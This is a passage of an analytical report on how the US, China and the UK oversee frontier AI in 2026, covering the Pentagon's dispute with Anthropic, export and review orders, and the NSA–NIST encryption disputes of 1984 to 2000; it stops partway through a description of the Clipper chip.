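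The rulings conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the designation. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Lin's evidence is strong, because Hegseth denounced the company's "arrogance" in his announcement and Michael listed its hostility in the press among the reasons its risk had risen in his memorandum. But the failed talks could explain part of what the Pentagon did. If a weapons maker builds its software on Claude, Anthropic's limits apply to that software, so a department that rejects those limits has reason to keep Claude out of its contractors' weapons. The talks do not explain a ban that covers agencies with no weapons or contractors' unrelated business.

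For now, the section 3252 designation and the wider bans are void, but the 2018 act still lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in work for the department. Contractors may have to find and report such uses, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

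The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that remained in February, so he may have been describing the company's earlier terms.

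### The Air Force letters and the NSA

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from the software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September or put all their Pentagon business at risk. The Air Force presumably relied on the 2018 act, since Lin had suspended the other designation. Within a month it told the same companies to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for the moment. A Pentagon official told the Times that this guidance was temporary and that the order to purge Anthropic was absolute. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, a government lawyer said the department was still removing Claude from its own systems and planned to finish by 30 September.

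Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos. Its senior officials argued that without the model, it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. A senior official who had recently left the government called giving it up "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon let the NSA continue on an "experimental" basis. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment".

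The exception is hard to reconcile with the fear of sabotage. If Anthropic might secretly alter its models, the Pentagon should have worried most about using one to probe Chinese and Russian networks. But the exception fits the Pentagon's complaint about contract terms quite well. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, according to Judge Lin's order, so the NSA could do this work without breaching either of the disputed limits.

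### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public. The bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of the engineers who had built the models. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish everyone's nationality.

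The government was concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Another company had apparently reported it. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said officials had given it no detailed written support for their position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm says the order is the first known American use of export powers of this kind. The order also went further than the Biden administration's control on model weights, because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights.

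It is unclear who in the government asked for the order or whether any department opposed it. Supporters of the administration denied that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic was involved. The government lifted the ban about two weeks later without public explanation, and the terms are also unclear. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have decided that it had never been serious.

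The White House also asked OpenAI in the same period to limit its top model to government-approved partners. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that OpenAI objected to this approach as unsustainable, and that both companies' models later went on wide release.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Officials contradicted one another about Anthropic all year, but only some of the contradictions show departments disagreeing. In the clearest case, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios in early September, "we trust Anthropic." A day later Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, as Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports. Both men spoke under their own names. The NSA's defence of Mythos is also good evidence of a disagreement, this one inside the Pentagon, although the public learned of it from unnamed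 officials.

Other contradictions have simpler explanations. In early March the Treasury, the State Department, Commerce and many other agencies dropped Claude because Trump had told them to. By mid-April the budget office was reportedly preparing a way for agencies to use Mythos, NASA had reportedly begun using it, and White House officials were discussing it with Amodei. In between, Lin had suspended Trump's directive, on 26 March, and Anthropic had announced Mythos, so the change need not have been defiance of the president. Trump later told Axios that he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

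Michael's friendly email of 4 March is not evidence of a dispute between departments either, because he had also written the memorandum calling the company hostile. Lin concluded that the government meant to punish Anthropic publicly and then make a deal quietly. A more charitable reading is that the designation was a bargaining tactic. On either reading, Michael was willing to sign a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable risk.

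The export order looks inconsistent with Commerce's own testing, since CAISI had apparently examined one of the models days earlier, but nothing public shows that CAISI's testers opposed the order. Lutnick's September statement of trust may only mean that his view had changed since June.

### Comparison with the voluntary process

Trump signed the order creating the voluntary review of frontier models on 2 June, ten days before Commerce acted. A policy therefore existed by then, but the departments had 60 days to design the process and had barely begun. Gold's account reverses the two events, which makes Commerce's action look like a stopgap before any policy existed.

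| | Supply-chain designation | Export order | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three days from ultimatum to announcement | Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day | Up to 30 days of government access for each model |
| Legal force | Binds contractors in Pentagon work | Bound Anthropic | None: a developer can decline |
| Notice and reasons | An ultimatum in a private meeting; written reasons came after the announcement | No detailed written support, by Anthropic's account | The developer starts the process; the test criteria are secret |
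| Appeal | To the Pentagon within 30 days, and to the courts | Officials lifted it before any known ruling | No enforceable rights under the order, but the developer can release the model anyway |

The voluntary review is the easiest of the three to plan for, since on paper a developer that takes part risks only a short delay. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold. Anthropic had three days' warning of the designation, but no one has described a comparable warning in June, and cooperating with the government's testers had not protected the company.

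### The argument over existing powers

The government has a reasonable case for using its existing powers. Officials who believe that a model on public sale can help attackers cannot wait for Congress, and the June order gives them no way to stop a release. Some in Washington also told Gold that flexibility is useful because detailed rules for such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, wants officials who answer to voters to make those decisions.

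This argument supports the Pentagon's insistence on its contract clause better than it supports the punishment. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and required the clause from the next supplier. Defense One reported that officials were circulating draft language in May that would have clarified the government's right to use private technology without outside conditions. With a general rule like that, every supplier would have known the terms in advance.

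Export controls were a poor fit for the danger. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, but the order excluded users by nationality. The order addressed the whole danger only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked in the Biden administration, objected that the administration was loosening controls on chips for China but had first used export controls on AI "to blast an American company".

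Critics also argue that such powers make a voluntary scheme coercive. The Brennan Center expects developers to fear legal and financial consequences if they release a model without the government's approval. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials told executives of the largest developers in late summer that the government would review new models, which makes the reviews sound mandatory.

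The critics' best example is the request to OpenAI, which seems to have had no legal force but arrived at about the time that Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. How far this influenced OpenAI is unknown. Anthropic's experience partly weakens their case, because a threat encourages companies to take part only if taking part protects them, and the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 despite Anthropic's long cooperation with CAISI. Some developers may conclude that showing officials a model early only gives them more time to find a reason to stop it.

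Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The bill that John Thune was negotiating would give the government the power to block such releases. But military contracts are a separate matter, so the Pentagon and Anthropic could still have the same argument about autonomous weapons.

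## The same questions in China and the United Kingdom

The American disputes of 2026 reached the public through leaks, television interviews and court filings. The governments of China and the United Kingdom also had to decide who would oversee AI and how strictly, but they work differently. In China one party controls every ministry, and in the United Kingdom ministers must publicly defend decisions that they argued against in private. Signs of similar disputes in both countries would suggest that the problem is not peculiar to Washington.

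### China's regulators and promoters

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls what people can read and publish online. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace headed by Xi Jinping, which gives it more influence than an ordinary ministry. Its officials get in trouble if a chatbot produces forbidden text about the party's history, but they gain little if a Chinese company overtakes OpenAI.

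Other bodies have more to gain from growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes manufacturers and telecoms companies and writes technical standards for them. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees its ethics. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment, including in data centres. A rule that slows Chinese developers has an obvious downside for officials in all three.

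### The 2023 rules on generative AI

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments for a month. In July it replaced them with "interim measures", which took effect on 15 August. The interim measures changed almost every clause of the draft that would have been expensive for companies.

| Subject | April draft | July interim measures |
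|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China | Services offered to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
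| After a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment and registration | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC, the three bodies above, the education and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator |

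The draft's accuracy clause was close to impossible to obey, because a language model produces likely text and no developer can guarantee that all of it is true. A strict official could have used the clause against any chatbot in the country. The final version requires only that developers make an effort to ensure accuracy.

For frontier models, the change in scope matters more than the narrower duty to register. The interim measures apply only once a laboratory offers the public a service, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without being covered. Narrowing the duty to register made less difference, because officials could treat almost any popular chatbot as capable of influencing opinion.

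The CAC conceded much less on political content. Both the draft and the final text require output to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. The final text adds several articles on promoting innovation, domestic chips and shared computing power, which read much more like the work of the industry ministry or the planning commission than of a content regulator.

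### What scholars infer about the bargaining

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the CAC was the clear leader among the agencies. He thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that the science ministry might gain influence. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he traced the ideas in such rules to scholars, companies and journalists, whose arguments officials pick up. By that account, objections to the April draft could have reached the people revising it through several channels, including the ministries.

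The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang puts more weight on the message the government wanted to send the industry. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the interim measures do little to protect the public and mainly signal support for growth. Her book *High Wire* (2024) describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators crack down too hard in response to signals from the top leaders, then ease off once the damage becomes visible. If that happened in 2023, the CAC may have retreated because the leadership was worried about a weak economy, rather than because another ministry defeated it.

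Seven agencies signed the final 2023 rules, but a longer list of signatories at that stage was routine. The CAC had also published its earlier drafts on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by itself, then issued the final rules with other agencies. However, the planning commission and the science ministry signed in 2023, and neither had signed those earlier rules. Bargaining between agencies therefore probably explains part of the loosening, but nobody outside the system can say which ministry asked for which deletion.

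In Washington, anonymous officials explained, perhaps selectively, who had objected to a leaked draft. China published its draft officially, which makes the wording more reliable than a leak, but the ministries' comments on it have stayed private, and an official who described them to a reporter would be taking a serious risk. When a clause disappears, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency was overruled, changed its mind, or proposed a harsh draft expecting to retreat.

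### The general AI law that China put off

The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and again in 2024. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 that would have created a national office for AI. Any general law would have raised the question of which agency had final authority. The interim measures avoid that question by requiring each agency to act within its existing duties.

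China's legislative plan for 2025 no longer listed an AI law and included only a commitment to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". Agencies that stood to lose authority may have resisted the law, but no such split is documented. Leaders could also have delayed it to keep the rules flexible while Chinese developers caught up.

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law instead. Since 1 January 2026 it has included an article that supports AI research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but doesn't name a lead agency for frontier models. Several bodies therefore share the work:

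- A national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance issued a second AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers the loss of human control over AI, but companies do not have to follow it.
- The industry ministry has its own committee for AI standards. In August 2025 it also published draft rules on ethics reviews of AI projects, which is a small sign against Sheehan's guess that the science ministry would gain.
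- The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing universities and laboratories. It has no power over developers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China still has the strongest power, since it can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market until the company has passed a security assessment and registered. Neither the American nor the British government has a general power like that. But the assessments focus on political and other harmful content, so they are more likely to stop a weak chatbot that produces banned political statements than a highly capable one that can hack into a power station.

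### The British evaluator and its partners

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was less than a year old. A science department suited a body that had to recruit researchers from universities and companies and persuade developers to share their models voluntarily. But the people who knew most about cyberattacks worked elsewhere, a drawback that CAISI also had in the Commerce Department.

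In Britain many of them work at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. A letter to MPs from Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, says the institute builds on the NCSC's knowledge of cyber security and works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on models whose scientific abilities have both civilian and military uses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the institute has since shared its findings with the NCSC and the national security agencies so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

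This is close to the arrangement that Uren and others recommended for Washington, in which a civilian body runs the tests and the intelligence agencies contribute expertise. No attempt by GCHQ to take over the testing has become public, though a private attempt might have gone unreported.

Kyle announced in February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). He wrote that the new name reflected its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. Kyle also said the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so the institute kept its work on loss of control.

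He made the announcement days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Many observers suspected him of courting the Trump administration, though the timing is the main evidence for that. The announcement isn't evidence of a dispute between departments, since the Home Office and the defence laboratory gained a partner and DSIT kept the institute.

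### Money, publication and access

The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is roughly $88 million, nearly nine times the American centre's $10 million appropriation.

British testers also publish more than the Americans have been allowed to since June, though ministers reveal only some of the testers' work. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later, when an MP asked which developers had provided their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some of the findings appear in the safety documents that developers publish.

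Parliament has had trouble examining the institute directly. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons business committee complained to the institute's director that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away, according to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026).

Developers can still decide how much the institute sees. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said that testers had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He argued that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had won this access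 through technical skill, without a law. He thought any change to a law had to be judged against an arrangement that was working.

That argument looked weaker by the end of September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Politico's sources said it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That office, led by Sean Cairncross, had already told the American centre in June to stop publishing.

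British skill had not declined in the meantime, so skill evidently did not guarantee access. A British statute might not have helped either. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, an American company under pressure from its own government could release the model elsewhere. The interruption was short. Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

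### Burnham breaks up the technology department

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute, AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety and telecoms to the culture department. Narayan now attends cabinet and works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a new AI Taskforce, chaired by the former government scientist Patrick Vallance, sits with First Secretary of State Louise Haigh in the prime minister's new office.

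Some people close to the policy objected openly. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former AI adviser Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Neither was a minister who had to defend the change. Clifford also has an interest in AI policy because he has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research funding agency. The chair of the Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

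The change closely resembles the American plan to move three officials from CAISI to the White House, since both bring government AI testers closer to the country's leader. Burnham made his change in a day and published a fact sheet, while the American plan emerged through leaks and rival explanations. A British prime minister can also rearrange departments largely as he likes, whereas a US president would need an act of Congress to abolish the Commerce Department.

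Several ministers still share responsibility for AI security under Burnham's arrangement. Under the October plans, Narayan leads the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems jointly with the culture department's cyber minister and the security minister, Dan Jarvis. Jarvis runs a separate programme on cyberattacks, including those that use AI. There is no public evidence of a dispute among the three over their responsibilities.

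### The promised bill

In Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ministers were then expected to have a draft ready by the end of that year and a consultation the following autumn. Neither had appeared by March 2026, according to a Computer Weekly commentary that month, *The upcoming King's Speech*.

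Ministers' answers became more cautious. In July 2025 Feryal Clark said the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). By January 2026 Narayan would say only that the government does not speculate about future sessions of Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The minister who answered for the government in the House of Lords on 16 July preferred "context-specific" regulation, in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries. When a peer asked whether the new prime minister supported this approach, the minister discussed the regulators' funding and expertise but did not mention the prime minister (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

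Burnham's arrival did not revive the bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier-AI legislation. The next day ministers declined to support a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though they were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). They also rejected a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

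In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, would address serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, noted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement gave regulators no new powers and put no duties on developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to hospitals, utilities and other operators that suffer an attack.

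Two parliamentary committees want the government to go much further. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposed a single AI regulator. In November, the Commons business committee called for a regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit a model's release (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The business committee would keep that regulator separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence while ministers decided what risks to accept. With the two separate, developers may also speak more freely to the institute's testers, who could not ban their products. Both committees oppose the government's policy, but they are part of Parliament, so their reports don't reveal what departments said to one another.

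### Splits and delays in Whitehall

The clearest reported split within the British government is over how closely to align with the European Union's AI rules. In May 2026 City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported that DSIT ministers had for months resisted proposals for closer alignment because they believed lighter regulation had attracted investment. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was promising to put Britain "at the heart of Europe", so DSIT's policy conflicted with one of his priorities. But the report relies on anonymous officials who had spoken to the Financial Times, and it does not identify which department wanted alignment. Starmer left office before the dispute led to a rule.

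Evidence about Downing Street and the other ministries is thinner. Burnham has admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico's sources also described strains inside the government over his plan for an international AI pact, though few of them knew what form it would take. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. This is disagreement about policy, but neither account identifies which departments hold which positions.

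The Treasury's position is even harder to determine. It has an obvious interest in investment by AI companies, but there is no good public evidence that it blocked or weakened the frontier bill. Burnham took responsibility for local economic growth policy away from it in July, but that change was unrelated to the rules for models.

The public record shows that the bill was delayed, and it points to several possible causes. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) gives one in its title. A few months later, the newspaper reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would take longer. The change of prime minister then gave officials another reason to wait. Narayan's fear of disturbing the institute's access to models is a further motive, and the only one a minister has explained at length in public.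 A hidden fight between departments could have contributed, but the delay makes sense without one.

### Cabinet responsibility and party coordination

British ministers follow the convention of collective responsibility. They can argue in cabinet committees, but once the government has a position they must defend it in public or resign, and a minister who publicly contradicts a colleague can expect to hear from Downing Street. When an MP asked Narayan about reports that anonymous officials in his department were "terrified" of Burnham's plans to devolve power, he replied that such briefings were mostly inaccurate. US officials, by contrast, contradicted each other in public in September, when Howard Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic and Emil Michael called it a supply-chain risk a day later.

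The convention hides disagreement and binds people only while they hold office. In September Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been a senior minister under Starmer, published an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene against the unsafe development of superintelligence. If he had worried about this as a minister, the public would probably not have known.

In China, the Communist Party coordinates the ministries through commissions that rank above them, and the CAC serves one of these commissions directly. A ministry that loses a dispute therefore has no independent legislature, independent court or free press to turn to, all of which American officials had in 2026. Chinese agencies are thus more likely to settle a dispute before anyone announces the result, though the April draft shows that they sometimes publish something before settling it.

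Trump shelved an order, heard from both camps and signed a shorter version within twelve days. Nothing similar happened in China or Britain. China replaced one published text with another without describing the debate behind the change. Britain never published a frontier AI bill, so there are no drafts to compare, and an official who wanted to weaken the rules only had to let the next deadline pass. If ministers add AI incidents to the cyber bill, their amendments will be the first British text on the subject that outsiders can follow from one version to the next.

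## Encryption standards: the NSA against the Commerce Department, 1984 to 2000

Outsiders can follow the American dispute over encryption more closely than any in Beijing or Whitehall, because much of the paperwork is now public. It includes a signed agreement between the two agencies involved, the NSA and NIST (called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988). Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. Strong encryption in foreign hands makes the NSA's codebreaking harder. NIST writes standards for civilian agencies, which banks and manufacturers often adopt too, and these users wanted strong encryption.

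### The directive of 1984

Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government computers and communications, with authority to review and approve all standards. The directive covered both classified systems and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

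The Commerce Department could still publish computer security standards, but only those that a steering group approved. The national security adviser chaired the group, and its six other members came from State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, the budget office and the CIA. Commerce had no seat on it, but did have a vote on the larger committee below, which was chaired by a Pentagon official and had a secretariat supplied by the NSA.

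Clinton Brooks, special assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the standards bureau from the work. EPIC, a privacy group and long-standing critic of the NSA, obtained the memorandum under freedom of information law and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The admission is credible because it embarrasses the official's own agency.

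The directive also responded to real problems. Foreign governments were intercepting American communications, and federal guidance on computer security was confused. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office called the directive a positive step.

Opposition grew after October 1986, when National Security Adviser John Poindexter issued a second directive, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986). It extended "sensitive" to cover information that could harm other government interests, including economic and agricultural ones. Raymond Kammer, the standards bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. His testimony appears in *Information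 Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Other witnesses feared that the NSA would start supervising commercial databases that carried government information.

### What Congress gave NIST

Representative Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, introduced a computer security bill in 1985. It fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. He tried again in 1987, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's directive in response. The bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987.

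The Act left classified systems to the NSA and gave NIST the authority to write standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. NIST had to coordinate with the NSA, but it could decide how far the NSA's technical guidelines suited civilian agencies. The president could reject or change a standard, but he could not delegate that power, and he had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision.

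During the debate, some proposed requiring NIST to use the NSA's guidelines. The House Government Operations Committee objected that NIST would then be in charge "on the surface" while the NSA determined most of the content. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) quoted an information industry lobbyist who called the final law "a tremendous step forward".

Congress was less generous with money. In fiscal 1988 NIST's computer security programme had 17 staff and an appropriation of about $1 million. Both more than doubled over the next few years, but from 1990 other agencies, mainly the Pentagon, supplied 30 to 40% of its funding. This civilian programme was supposed to be independent of the NSA, but it relied on the NSA's parent department for a good part of its budget.

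### The memorandum of 1989

In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how their agencies would carry out the Act. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed for NIST. Two years earlier he had criticised Poindexter's directive before Congress. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the memorandum, which departs from the Act in several places.

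| Subject | Computer Security Act, 1987 | Memorandum, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's part in NIST's work on encryption | NIST uses the NSA's guidelines where it finds them suitable | NIST will request the NSA's assistance on all such matters |
| Review before the public sees a proposal | None required | A working group, with three members from each agency, reviews every security technique |
| A disagreement between the agencies | NIST has final authority over the standards it develops | After 60 days either agency can take it to the two cabinet secretaries, and it may go on to the president; nobody acts until it is resolved |
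| Notice to Congress if the president intervenes | Required | Not mentioned |

The clause on disagreements gave the NSA something close to a right to approve NIST's standards. The agency could not impose a standard on NIST, but it could block one for as long as the two disagreed. Delay hurt NIST more than the NSA, because it left NIST without a standard and the world with a little less encryption, an outcome the NSA could tolerate.

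In May 1989, Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office criticised the arrangement before a House subcommittee. The memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary, and a determined secretary could still have run the programme as Congress intended. But in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) was "struck by the extent of influence NSA appears to retain". He also pointed out that a president could now stop a standard at the research stage without Congress hearing of it.

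Kammer told the Los Angeles Times for *The Nation* (1989) that the agreement provided "a structure for discussions" when national security and civilian needs conflicted. In a joint letter that December, the agencies denied that the NSA had a veto. They argued that the appeals clause covered only rare questions of national security, mostly about encryption, and that officials had to settle these before the public got involved. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department added that neither agency had used the appeals process.

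That record doesn't prove that the agencies agreed, since an agency that drops whatever its partner dislikes has no need to appeal either. The working group took up the standard for digital signatures within weeks of the signing, and that case gives a better idea of whether the agencies agreed or one was giving way to the other.

### A signature standard that could not encrypt

A digital signature shows who sent an electronic message and that nobody has changed it since. The sender's computer condenses the message into a short digest and combines the digest with a private key that only the sender has. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

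The best-known signature method in 1989 was RSA, named for its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. RSA can also encrypt, since anyone can use a person's public key to scramble a message that only that person's private key will unscramble. This lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open network, which is the hard part of communicating privately. A federal signature standard based on RSA would have put this ability into every computer that needed to sign a tax return or a purchase order.

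NIST invited proposals for a public-key standard in 1982 but abandoned the project at the NSA's request. In 1989 NIST's members of the working group wanted a method that could sign messages and exchange keys, and preferred RSA. The NSA preferred its own method, which could only sign. NIST proposed the NSA's method as the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991.

This account comes from NIST memoranda that congressional auditors examined and that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility obtained through a lawsuit. The NSA's Clinton Brooks objected that the memoranda did not show every level of discussion and that NIST's management had agreed with the NSA. He may well have been right, but that would mean NIST's leaders had sided with the NSA against their own technical staff, which probably would not have reassured Socolar.

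NIST offered another explanation, that companies would have had to pay royalties to use RSA and it wanted a standard that was free for everyone. But in 1993, NIST proposed to settle a patent dispute by letting the company that licensed RSA collect royalties on the new standard too, in some cases until 2010. It dropped this plan after most prospective users objected. NIST probably did want to avoid patents, but it was evidently more willing to give up free use than the NSA's method.

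The public had more influence over the standard's strength. In the first round of comments, critics outnumbered supporters 90 to 13. Many thought the 512-bit numbers the method relied on were too small to resist attack for long. NIST raised the maximum to 1,024 bits and issued the final standard in May 1994. Although the NSA had kept encryption out of the federal standard, large software companies had by then built RSA into their products and treated it as the industry's standard.

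### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced a different approach on 16 April 1993. It would let the public have strong encryption as long as the government could get the keys. A telephone chip called Clipper would provide both the encryption and the government's access.

The FBI wanted the Clipper chip because an encrypted call makes a lawful wiretap useless. AT&T was preparing to sell a telephone scrambler that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal encryption standard since 1977, and the bureau could expect many more such products. The NSA designed the chip and its secret encryption method, Skipjack. The NSA director said his agency was only a technical adviser to the FBI and NIST. The Justice Department chose who would hold the keys, and NIST issued the federal standard and ran the programme. No department seems to have fought the plan in public.

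Holding copies of keys for later use by the authorities is called key escrow. Clipper's version worked like this:

1. Officials program each chip with a serial number and its own permanent key. They split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other. NIST stores one part and an office in the Treasury stores the other.
2. When two people make a secure call, their telephones agree on a temporary key for that call, and the chips use it to scramble the conversation.
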